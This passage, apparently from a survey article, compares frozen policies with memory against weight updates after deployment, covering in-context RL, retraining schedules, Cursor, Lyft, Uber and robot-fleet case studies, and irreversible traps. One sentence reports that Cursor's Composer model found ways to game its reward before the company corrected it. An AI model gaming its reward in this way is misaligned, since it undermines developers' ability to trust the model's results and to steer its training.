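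Abel and colleagues suspect that any definition built on words like "learning" and "convergence" will need some arbitrary reference point of this kind. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent ever settles. A more useful question is what a frozen policy with memory can achieve, and what changing the weights would add. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of work on language models, takes this approach. It defines continual learning without specifying where a system keeps its new abilities, and treats the choice between the weights and the software around the model as a design decision.

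### Why the best policy from a fixed dataset adapts

The two-route robot is a small case of a general result from Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. A fixed dataset $D$ seldom identifies the environment completely. Many environments $M$ agree with everything in the data and differ only in situations that the data leave out. Given prior probabilities, the dataset determines how likely each of these environments is, and the best policy maximises the average return over them:

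$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|D)}\big[V_\pi^{M}(s_0)\big].$$

Even if its sensors show the full state, an agent with this objective cannot see which environment it is in. Acting well despite a hidden fact like this generally requires memory, so the best policy is generally adaptive. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that in some problems every policy without memory, however pessimistic, does far worse than the best adaptive one. But memory adds nothing if the data identify the environment, or if the same actions are best in every plausible environment.

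The policy does not need the whole history. It needs the current state and a set of ratios showing how far the history $h$ has changed the probability of each environment:

$$b(M) = \frac{P(M \mid h, D)}{P(M \mid D)}.$$

After one failure on the left route, the ratio for "left is open" falls from 1 to 0 and the ratio for "right is open" rises from 1 to 2. The policy is a fixed function of these inputs, and the proof does not require its weights to change.

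One of the paper's examples shows why pessimism cannot replace adaptation. An agent has to leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked, and a picture indicates which one. If the agent misreads an unfamiliar picture, a policy without memory keeps pushing the same locked door until time runs out, because its observations never change. An adaptive policy tries another door. Pessimism does not help here because the agent has no safer door to prefer. It is workable when a driver must choose between a well-recorded main road and a little-known side street, since the driver can take the main road. But an adaptive driver can also try the side street and turn back if it is blocked.

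To compute the ideal policy that the theorem describes, developers would need the probabilities of all plausible environments, which Ghosh and colleagues concede nobody can estimate well in most applications. Their practical method trains several value functions that fit the same data but differ elsewhere, and lets the policy give more weight to those its experience supports.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this should change what developers aim for when an agent will have a chance to adapt. Training on a fixed dataset usually pushes the agent towards actions that the data contain. If drivers took the left route on 999 trips in 1,000, an imitator will try the right one about once in 1,000 attempts, even at a site where the left route is blocked. Memory helps little when the agent almost never tries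 the alternative. Changing the weights by trial and error has the same weakness, because it can only reinforce actions that the agent sometimes takes. Ni and colleagues therefore want training to produce a policy that remembers, keeps uncertain actions available and corrects itself. Their argument depends on the agent having enough attempts to make up for those it uses to try uncertain actions, so the two-route robot gains nothing from being adaptable if it has only one attempt.

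### How developers train a policy to learn

Developers can produce such a policy by meta-learning, which means training an agent on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a task from a large collection, such as a warehouse with one of its routes blocked.
2. Let the policy make several attempts at the task, keeping its memory from one attempt to the next.
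3. Add up the reward from all the attempts.
4. Adjust the weights to raise this total, averaged over many tasks.
5. Freeze the weights and deploy the policy on a new task.

Meta-learning is a search for a Bayes-optimal agent, restricted to the learning methods that one network can carry out. Domain randomisation also trains on many environments, but a policy with no memory between attempts can't use information from the first attempt in later ones. In meta-learning, a failed first attempt can raise the total reward across attempts, because the information it provides can improve the later ones.

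Researchers call the resulting ability in-context reinforcement learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes two ways of training it. One uses ordinary reinforcement learning on a network with memory, as in the procedure above. An early version, RL², trained recurrent networks, which carry a summary of their past from step to step.

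The other way to train a policy that can adapt once frozen is to have it imitate a learning algorithm. In algorithm distillation, developers run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks, from its first attempts until it stops improving, and record everything. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from all that came before it. The later actions in every record are better than the early ones, so the network has to reproduce the improvement to predict them well. In one test, the tasks were choices between options with unknown payouts, and the best options were the opposite of those in training. The frozen network still did better as its history grew, so it had not simply memorised the training tasks.

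Wang and colleagues studied how a frozen network can do this. Their transformer reads a record of states and rewards and estimates how valuable a given state is. They analysed a particular setting of its weights, under which each layer performs one step of temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating value:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_i \big( R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{i+1} - w_l^\top \phi_i \big)\, \phi_i.$$

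Here $\phi_i$ is a list of features describing the $i$-th state in the record, and $R_{i+1}$ is the reward that followed it. The bracket measures how far the current estimate is from the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The numbers $w_l$ exist only while the network processes its input, and each layer improves them a little. They are not among the network's trained weights, so the network can run a learning algorithm internally while those weights stay frozen.

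Wang and colleagues prove that this setting is one of the best possible for the training objective, and that the error in the estimates shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows. The proof covers only estimating value, not choosing actions, and it uses a simplified transformer and an input that lists every state. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find this setting, although training did in earlier experiments.

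### Do language models learn from remembered rewards?

A simpler approach, which needs no special training, is to paste a language model's earlier attempts and their rewards into its prompt and ask it to try again. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) call this direct in-context reinforcement learning and test whether the rewards make any difference.

In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, tried the same programming problems up to 50 times and the same simulated science tasks up to ten times. Its prompt held at most ten earlier attempts. The model did clearly better with this memory than without it. Performance hardly changed when the researchers reversed the rewards (giving the worst attempts the best scores), replaced them with random numbers, or left them out.

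The second experiment gave six models the same five attempts at each programming problem and varied only the rewards. In 213 of 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better than it did without memory. In another 133 it improved, but did at least as well with random or reversed rewards as with true ones. True rewards gave the best results in only 14. This count may understate the effect of rewards, because ties count as evidence that rewards don't matter.

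The models seem to have improved mostly by imitating what was in the prompt. The share of Qwen's programs that matched one of ten stored attempts was 16% without a memory and 34% with those attempts in the prompt. The worst attempt reappeared in 0.7% of programs when it was not in the prompt, 3.1% when it was, and still 2.5% when the prompt also gave its low reward. Telling the model not to repeat its earlier attempts made almost no difference. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the share of programs that matched it from 3.0% to 13.2%, a much larger effect than any change of reward.

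This copying would hurt the two-route robot, since a record of a failed trip by the left route would make another such trip more likely. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the raw attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, the copying disappeared. Their results are a reason not to assume that a language model learns from rewards just because its scores rise as its memory fills. But the researchers did not test models with more than 100 billion weights or networks trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning, so the results do not show that frozen policies in general cannot learn from rewards.

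A robotics experiment needs similar care. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Zeva*, gave a frozen robot policy a memory of its actions and what each one changed. On a set of simulated tasks, the share completed at least once rose from 26% after one attempt to 73% after four. A robot with no memory could also succeed eventually by retrying. If every attempt had an independent 26% chance, four attempts would give

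$$1 - 0.74^4 \approx 70\%.$$

Real tasks differ in difficulty, and a robot that always fails the hard ones gains little from retrying, so the figure without memory is probably lower than 70%. Measuring what the memory contributes would require comparing the 73% with the result of four attempts by the same robot with its memory wiped between attempts.

Memory is harder to use when the environment changes. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of frozen policies in changing environments, Run and Ding (2026) point out that old experience can become misleading and then useful again if earlier conditions return. In a warehouse where the gate never moves, one failure on the left route rules it out for good. A policy trained only on such warehouses gets no practice at retrying a failed route, so it may keep avoiding the left route after somebody moves the gate to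 the right one. The policy has to infer both which memories still apply and what they imply. Run and Ding note that many evaluations measure only average improvement or performance on new tasks, neither of which shows whether an agent recovers after a change. They recommend measuring recovery directly and testing agents with deliberately outdated memories.

### Memory compared with weight updates

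*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does include such changes. It tests language-model agents on sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names and prices sometimes in cents and sometimes in dollars. It earns more if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned is out of date.

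To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran every agent twice, with and without memory of earlier problems, and calculated how much of the possible improvement memory produced:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{reward with memory} - \text{reward without}}{\text{maximum reward} - \text{reward without}}.$$

The two-route robot would score (9.5 − 5)/(10 − 5), or 90%. It can't reach 100%, because even an ideal learner sometimes has to fail once to find the open route. The best system in the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, scored 25.4%. Its developer has since replaced that model with a newer one. Agents often held on to early, mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

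Asawa and colleagues conclude that a plain record of the full history works better than purpose-built memory systems, but their figures only partly support this. With GPT-5.4, the full history gained 20.1%, against 7.8% for the model's own notes and 8.6% for an edited list of lessons, which was also the most expensive system to run. But a system that retrieved selected memories gained 20.2%, and the margins of error were wide. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a later benchmark built around office work, also found that continual learning is a major challenge for the software around current models.

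None of the systems in Asawa and colleagues' comparison changed its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods directly, using the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. It used 109 tasks from four environments: repairs to one code library, file handling in simulated apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries to one financial database. The agent met the tasks one at a time and made 16 attempts per round. Only the first round on each task, before the agent had adapted to that task, counted towards its score, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

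The memory method kept records of past attempts in the agent's prompt. The main method for updating weights was GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its round, then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts in a round earn the same reward, the weights do not change. The table gives success rates in per cent. Its memory results are for the rule with the best average, which stored successful attempts until space ran out.

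| What changed in use | Code library | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Memory | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Memory alone improved the average by 20.6 percentage points, and weight updates alone improved it by 8.2. Adding weight updates to this memory rule gained another 2.2 points, which is small enough to be chance. Adding them to a memory rule that also stored failed attempts gained 6.3 points, with improvement in all 20 task sequences. A different weight-update method, which trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen extra information, lowered the average to 27.1% when used alone.

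The two kinds of learning also changed the agent's behaviour in different ways. With memory, the agent stopped looking up things it already knew, such as how an app worked, but it also skipped checks that each new task required. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. Adding GRPO restored much of this checking, probably because attempts that included checks earned higher rewards. So even where weight updates add little to the average score, they can improve how an agent uses its memory.

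This is good evidence that a frozen model can do most of the adapting when its tasks share one environment. However, each sequence had only 21 to 44 tasks. In the longest sequence, which used the database, weight updates alone did about as well as memory alone, so a longer trial might favour weight updates more. The agent also had an automatic grader and a fresh copy of the environment for every attempt, which a robot in a real warehouse would not have.

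*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) is less favourable to memory. It compared eight methods, mostly on the slightly older Qwen3-8B, and concluded that changing the prompt is not enough to handle most kinds of change. In the table, self-distillation means training the model on new material while keeping it close to its previous version.

| What changes | Rewriting the prompt | Updating the weights |
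|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks in turn | Fast gains, mostly lost at the next task | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three |
| Facts in Wikipedia | Learned the most new facts, but damaged unchanged ones | GRPO learned some new facts without that damage; self-distillation did badly |
| Share prices after company reports, year by year | Failed to predict later years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years; GRPO got worse |
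| Linked steps in an email app | Success on three-step chains rose from 32% to 47% | A smaller model rose from 0% to 40% |

No method was best in every case. GRPO worked well for clear-cut changes of fact but did badly when rewards were noisy, as with share prices. Self-distillation showed the opposite pattern.

The two studies differ partly because they use different kinds of memory. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept full records of past attempts. The prompt-based methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* edited a single set of instructions from stage to stage, so new lessons could overwrite old ones. A system that stored separate instructions for each task and retrieved the right ones would avoid much of this forgetting. Most of the training material in that paper came with correct answers, so the paper compares places to store new knowledge more than it tests learning by trial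 and error.

### Where memory gives out

The most obvious limit on a frozen policy is how much experience fits in its input. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) kept training a model on one difficult problem at a time. For each problem, the model made 512 attempts before each of 50 weight updates, at a cost of about $500. At around 16,000 tokens each, the 25,600 attempts came to roughly 410 million tokens. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, could take in only 32,768 tokens at once, enough for two attempts. Even the million-token input that Amodei described would hold only about 60. A frozen model can store the rest elsewhere and retrieve summaries or the best examples, but it never processes all of its experience together. Weight updates can draw on every attempt, though they don't preserve the details.

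An agent that relies on memory also has trouble with distant causes. If fast charging in March wears out a robot's battery by June, the robot must still have a record of March and connect the two events. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The email tasks in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* test something close to this, because each step depended on something the agent had done earlier, such as creating a label. Success fell as the chains grew longer, whether the agent used memory or new weights. The model with updated weights completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 7% of ten-step chains.

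Kwon and colleagues found a more specific weakness. The model did no worse on science tasks when they shuffled the middle steps of the stored attempts, so it was probably not tracking which action had led to which result. GRPO doesn't trace causes step by step either, because it gives each attempt a single score. But over thousands of attempts, actions that contribute to success will appear more often in the high-scoring ones. A prompt that holds ten attempts provides much weaker evidence of this kind. Neither study tested delays of weeks or months, like the one between the charging and the worn battery.

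The third limit is that in-context adaptation relies on skills the policy acquired in training. Ni and colleagues warn that these may not be enough when the real environment differs greatly from the training data. A robot that has learned to search for open routes can find one in a new building, but that skill does not teach it to use an unfamiliar gripper. The limit is hard to locate precisely, because a network that contains a general learning algorithm could in principle acquire skills that its training never included. Which skills it can acquire depends on how general the algorithm is and how much the network can hold in memory.

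Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that scientific discovery lies beyond this limit, because it requires ideas that are in nobody's training data. A frozen model can use its earlier attempts to write a better next prompt, but the model itself does not improve. Their method also changes what the model trains for. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, whereas a discovery needs only one excellent answer, so they maximise

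$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the best results. Suppose one policy always scores 0.5, and another scores 1 on one attempt in ten and 0 otherwise. The average favours the first policy, 0.5 to 0.1. With $\beta = 10$, the new objective favours the second, 7.7 to 5.

In January 2026 the method set records on most of the problems the researchers tried. It cut the running time of one piece of graphics-chip code to 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human version. On a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The earlier bound came from AlphaEvolve, which searches by prompting frozen models. The new record came from an open model, while the earlier AI results had needed stronger closed ones. The researchers also ran an evolutionary search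 with their own model frozen, but that comparison is less informative because the model's short input limit cut off many of the search's answers.

These results are good evidence that weight updates can improve a model's solutions more than memory alone can on a problem unlike those it was trained on, but they are not evidence that the model must learn from actions with real consequences. A computer scored every attempt, a bad answer wasted only computing time, and the researchers needed the final solution, not the trained model. A robot with an unfamiliar gripper could practise this way only if a simulator reproduced the gripper's behaviour.

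## How often deployed systems need updating, and what they gain

Even if no simulator reproduces the unfamiliar gripper, the robot does not have to learn on the spot. Its developers can let it use the gripper under its existing policy, collect the results, retrain the policy elsewhere, test the new version, install it, and repeat the cycle. Periodic retraining lies between freezing a policy and updating it after every action, and it lets the developers examine every version before it acts.

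A round can last months or seconds. The best length depends on how fast the policy goes out of date and what a release costs. Suppose that a warehouse fleet's daily losses grow by \$20 for every day since the last update, and that training and testing a new version costs \$4,000. With $\tau$ days between releases, the average daily cost is

$$\frac{20\,\tau}{2} + \frac{4000}{\tau}.$$

The average daily cost is lowest, at \$400, with a release every 20 days. Weekly releases would cost \$641 a day and quarterly ones \$944. The best interval is $\sqrt{2c/\rho}$, where $c$ is the cost of a release and $\rho$ is the daily growth in losses. If a memory lets the frozen policy handle three quarters of the change, $\rho$ falls to \$5 and the best interval doubles to 40 days. If instead a release costs only \$10, the best interval is one day. The calculation assumes that retraining always restores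 full performance, which is optimistic.

### How many rounds a problem needs

Even in an environment that never changes, an agent may need more than one round of data collection. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) worked out how many rounds it needs. They count rounds instead of episodes because they had in mind fields such as medicine and education, where a new policy has to pass slow internal tests before release but can then collect a lot of data quickly. They call each round a "deployment", although the same mathematics applies to trials at a test site.

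In this definition, the agent has $K$ rounds of at most $N$ episodes each. It must then output a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The batch size $N$ can be large, but it must not grow exponentially with the length of the task. Without this limit, one round would always be enough, because the agent could try practically every policy in an exponentially large batch. Offline learning is the case $K=1$.

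A second round can help so much because the agent can build on what it learned in the first. On the 20-step lock, a first round of 1,000 random attempts usually reveals about ten presses. In the second round, the agent can repeat those ten presses and then continue at random, which usually reveals the rest. An agent can find the combination with about two million attempts in one round, 1,000 in each of two rounds, or one in each of 21 rounds. Larger rounds are a poor substitute for more rounds. A lock with 200 steps would take nearly 20 rounds of 1,000 attempts, and collecting a thousand times as much data per round would only halve the number of rounds.

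Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ features. In the worst case, the number of rounds is at least of the order of

$$\frac{H}{\lceil \log_d (NH) \rceil},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The denominator corresponds to the ten presses per round in the lock. It measures how many steps further into the task one batch can take the agent. Until the agent knows how to get through the early steps, it cannot collect useful data about the later ones. The paper gives the example of a treatment in several stages. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may drop out, and the hospital learns little about the second.

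The bound rises to the order of $dH$ if the agent must use one deterministic policy throughout each round. On the lock, such a policy makes the same presses a thousand times and learns no more than from one attempt. A company with many users can avoid this by giving different users different versions at the same time. Huang and colleagues describe algorithms that nearly achieve both bounds.

These worst-case results support a limited number of rounds rather than endless learning. Once the agent has completed its $K$ rounds in an unchanging environment, its developers can freeze it. Very few rounds may be enough for short tasks and for tasks in which the agent can start from any situation.

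### Old data and a little new interaction

Most companies already have records before the first round begins. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, treat such records as free and ask how many new episodes the agent must add. Their answer depends on how well the old and new data together cover the policies that might be best. For a single choice among several options, the requirement reduces to

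$$n_{\text{old}}(a) + n_{\text{new}}(a) \;\ge\; \frac{\beta}{\max(\Delta_a,\, \varepsilon)^2}.$$

The left side is the number of records of option $a$. On the right, $\Delta_a$ is how much worse the option is than the best one, $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall the designers will accept, and $\beta$ depends on the noise and the required certainty. Options much worse than the best one therefore need few records.

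The warehouse log has 900 trips by the long route and four by the short one. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 5 seconds and $\beta$ is 2,500. If the short route is really 40 seconds slower, two trips are enough to rule it out, so the robot needs no new ones. If it is 20 seconds faster, the robot needs 100 records of it and must make 96 new trips. Without the log, the robot would have to make over 100 trips in either case.

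For the linear environments that Huang and colleagues studied, Wagenmaker and Pacchiano give an algorithm that uses close to the smallest possible number of new episodes. They also construct a case in which combining old data with new interaction works better than using either alone. This advantage depends on counting only the new episodes. They cite an earlier proof that if episodes collected under the old policy count too, combining the two has no advantage in the worst case.

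New interaction can be worthwhile even when it doesn't change the policy. Suppose the log contains only trips by the long route, and the long route happens to be the best. A robot that copies the log is already optimal, but nobody can confirm this until the robot has tried the short route. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that data good enough to find a nearly optimal policy may not be good enough to confirm that the policy is nearly optimal.

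### Code editors that learn from their users

Most field evidence comes from companies describing their own products. They have little reason to publish failed attempts, so their results show what is possible better than they show what is typical.

Cursor Tab, the tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for a suggestion is

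$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a one-in-four chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The training method requires this speed. Like GRPO, it reinforces actions that earned high rewards, but the calculation is only valid for actions chosen by the current policy, so each update makes the earlier data stale. Behdin and colleagues accept that the need for speed comes from the method and not from the environment, so the two-hour cycle is not evidence that programmers' habits change every two hours. They also describe the reward as covering a single step, and tasks that short need very little repetition according to the theory of rounds.

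Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, users would accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They would see fewer unwanted suggestions and be distracted less, but the tool would not necessarily write more of their code. Acceptance rate is also an imperfect measure of quality. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on it could favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that users keep. Cursor's reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, but its published figures do not show how much accepted code users kept.

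Cursor compared the new model only with its predecessor, so the figures measure the effect of the new training as a whole. A model retrained every week on the same kind of feedback might have done as well. Rewards can also come from sources other than live feedback. GitHub trained a similar product by reinforcement learning with an automatic grader that judges the suggested edits.

Cursor has since extended live training to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer, so they use real users' reactions as rewards. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from users' sessions, adjust all the model's weights, and release the new version if a set of tests shows no significant decline. The cycle takes about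 five hours.

Cursor evaluated the changes to Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different users different versions. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains for a model that had learned most of its skills before release. Cursor also had to correct the reward when the model found ways to game it. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, a substantial improvement on Composer 2, it credited more training, more complex training environments and new learning methods.

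Live updates to shared weights can correct habits that annoy many users, but they are poorly suited to recording what one programmer prefers. A frozen model could keep notes on each user's past corrections instead. Cursor's published results do not compare its updated model with a frozen one that keeps such notes, so they do not show how much of the gain requires new weights.

### Matching drivers to riders

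Lyft and Uber use similar methods to match drivers with riders, but update them at very different speeds. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes Lyft's system, which estimates how much an available driver can expect to earn over the next few hours at each place and time. The system can then value a trip by where it leaves the driver as well as by its fare.

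Suppose a driver in Oakland at 7 am can expect \$225, and a \$45 trip ends in San Francisco, where drivers can expect \$200. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, the trip leaves the driver 45 + 200 − 225 = \$20 better off than average. A \$45 trip to a suburb where drivers can expect only \$150 leaves the driver \$30 worse off. Every few seconds, the system picks the set of matches between waiting riders and available drivers that has the highest total gain.

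The system then uses each match to correct its estimates:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma^{d}\, V(s') - V(s)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the fare, $d$ is the length of the trip, and $s$ and $s'$ are the driver's situations before and after it. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, the trip to San Francisco raises the Oakland estimate by \$2, to \$227. The estimate gradually falls when drivers wait without a rider. In Miami, the estimates rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and returned to it several days later.

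Lyft tested the system for a month with a switchback test, turning it on and off for everyone in a region at once. Splitting users into two groups would not have worked because both groups would have shared the same drivers. In a simplified version of the design, a random draw decides whether the system is on in a given time slot. The next slot gets the opposite setting, and a week later all the settings are reversed. Conditions took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so Lyft needed slots of more than four hours and discarded the data from around each switch.

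Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a system that also estimates drivers' future earnings, but with a neural network that the company retrains every week. Uber explains that live learning is difficult because unstable algorithms would affect how real people travel. If the network's estimates become less accurate between updates, the matching system automatically relies on them less. Uber also used switchback tests and has introduced the system in more than 400 cities.

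| Company | When estimates change | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Continuously, from new matches | 13% fewer requests without an available driver; 3% fewer cancellations by riders; 1% more five-star ratings |
| Uber | Weekly | 2.2% fewer cancellations by riders; 0.52% higher driver earnings |

Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at over \$30 million a year. The test was well designed, but it compared the new system with Lyft's existing matching algorithm, which did not account for drivers' future earnings in this way. It therefore tested the effects of looking further ahead and learning live together. Uber's results suggest that looking ahead helps even with weekly updates. The similar falls in cancellations do not show that live learning adds little, because the two companies started from different algorithms and served different markets. To measure what live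 learning contributes, Lyft would have to compare its current estimates with the same estimates recalculated once a week.

A frozen policy could also react to some sudden changes. If it received the current numbers of riders and drivers as inputs, it could raise its estimates on New Year's Eve without changing any weights. But its developers would need to have trained it on similar shortages. When Lyft began its project in 2020, the pandemic had disrupted demand in ways that few earlier records showed. Uber is now exploring real-time learning, so it evidently sees room to improve on weekly retraining.

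### Robots that practise in rounds

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They first trained the model on demonstrations and then improved it in rounds:

1. The robots attempt the task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator steps in to correct mistakes.
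2. A second network learns from all the data so far to predict how long the robot still needs to finish.
3. The researchers use these predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected, and retrain the policy with the labels as an extra input.
4. In use, the policy receives the label "better", so it produces actions of that kind.

Each round starts from the original pretrained model instead of the latest version, which the researchers found useful for avoiding drift.

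Four robots made 300 attempts per round to learn to fold T-shirts and shorts. Their success rate passed 90% after the first round, and they folded 50% more items per hour after two rounds. Box assembly used 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with human corrections. The robots' output fell after the first round but reached twice its initial level after the second.

On the harder laundry and espresso tasks, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the same model trained only on demonstrations, and about half as many attempts failed. Both versions had the same pretraining and demonstrations, so this comparison isolates the value of the robots' own experience better than Cursor's or Lyft's comparisons do. Amin and colleagues worked in batches for convenience, found that one round was often enough for a large improvement, and evaluated a fixed policy at the end, so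 their results do not show that robots must learn continuously.

*Learning While Deploying* tests faster updates on a fleet of 16 robots, which receive new weights every 50 training steps. The fleet uses a distributed training system described in *SOP* (2026). Each method that learned during deployment had four hours to do so, which gave it about 60 robot-hours of new data. The eight tasks included restocking shelves and longer jobs such as making tea. Scores run from 0 to 1, and in the long tasks a robot received half marks for a step it completed imperfectly.

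| Training | All eight tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Physical Intelligence's method, reimplemented | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| New method, fixed dataset only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| New method, fixed dataset and then learning in use | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The last two rows show that new experience helped, especially with long tasks, but not whether the fast updates mattered, because the last version also had 60 more robot-hours of data. Comparing it with a version trained once on those 60 hours would have tested this. The reimplemented method is a weak stand-in for learning in rounds, because it trained a single policy for all tasks, while Amin and colleagues trained a specialist policy for each.

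*Learning from Fleet Experience* includes a direct test of update frequency. Sixteen robots learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box, and the researchers varied how often the robots received the latest weights. Each success rate comes from 120 test attempts.

| Training steps between updates | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 75.0% |
| 500 | 86.7% |
| 1,500 | 80.0% |

The difference between 500 and 1,500 steps could be due to chance. The drop at 100 steps is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that a company can update too often. The paper's explanation is that very short intervals may leave too little experience from each version of the policy.

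The amount of experience mattered too. With only eight robots, further learning left the policy worse than it started on two of the five tasks, including phone packing. With 96 robots, success at phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The method takes the last few seconds before each failure, finds similar moments in successful attempts, and trains the policy more heavily on what those robots did next. A small fleet may not produce enough successful attempts to contain such moments. Without this search, the 16-robot success rate fell from 86.7% to 64.2%.

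The three robot systems also differ in how they use old data. Amin and colleagues retrain on everything collected for the task, and *Learning While Deploying* mixes old records with new ones. *Learning from Fleet Experience* trains only on the fleet's recent successes at this stage, without the original demonstrations and corrections. Its strong results show that further training doesn't always need the old data, although the starting weights still reflect it.

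The 96-robot experiment only loosely resembled deployment. The robots made 9,834 attempts in a day, and operators labelled the results and reset the scene between attempts, which a customer who had bought a packing robot is unlikely to do. The researchers also measured success on two robots that had contributed no data, so the improvement did not depend on each robot learning its own quirks. A manufacturer could do all of this training on its own premises and sell a frozen policy, if the customers' phones and boxes were similar enough to those used in training.

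## Can trial and error be safe when some mistakes are permanent?

The robots that learned to pack phones could fail thousands of times because operators reset the scene between attempts. An agent in use may have nobody to reset anything, and some mistakes can't be undone, such as a delivery robot rolling into a canal. Theorists use the term "trap" for a situation where reward is poor and no action leads back out. Traps weaken the case for learning after deployment, which usually assumes that an agent can make up for its mistakes by performing better later.

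### Two doors that look alike

Suppose an agent has to go through one of two identical doors. Behind one it earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever, behind the other it earns 0 for ever, and it cannot turn back. It takes the left door with probability $p$. If the left door is the good one, the agent loses $1-p$ per step on average, compared with an agent that knew the answer. If the right door is the good one, it loses $p$. Averaged over the two possible worlds, the loss per step is

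$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}p = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The result is the same for every $p$, so no exploration rule does better than any other. Over 1,000 steps the agent loses 500 on average, and it learns which world it is in only when it can no longer use the information. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Kosoy (2019) gives another version in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts in a good state and stays there as long as it repeats one action, while the other action leads to a trap. In a second world, the two actions swap effects. For any learner, at least one of these worlds makes total regret grow in proportion to time.

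The warehouse robot choosing between an open route and a locked gate started with just as little information, but it could turn round after a wrong guess, so it lost only one delivery. Freezing the policy doesn't help at the doors either, because a frozen policy also has to go through one of them and loses the same half unit per step. To do better, the agent needs information from a source other than trying the doors.

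### Worlds without traps

Most theoretical results on exploration assume that no mistake is permanent. Usually they assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state, so the only harm from a mistake is having to go back. Others assume that someone returns the agent to its starting point after every episode. Researchers can also change what counts as a loss, by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state. An agent behind the bad door then loses nothing after the first step, because every action there is equally worthless. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

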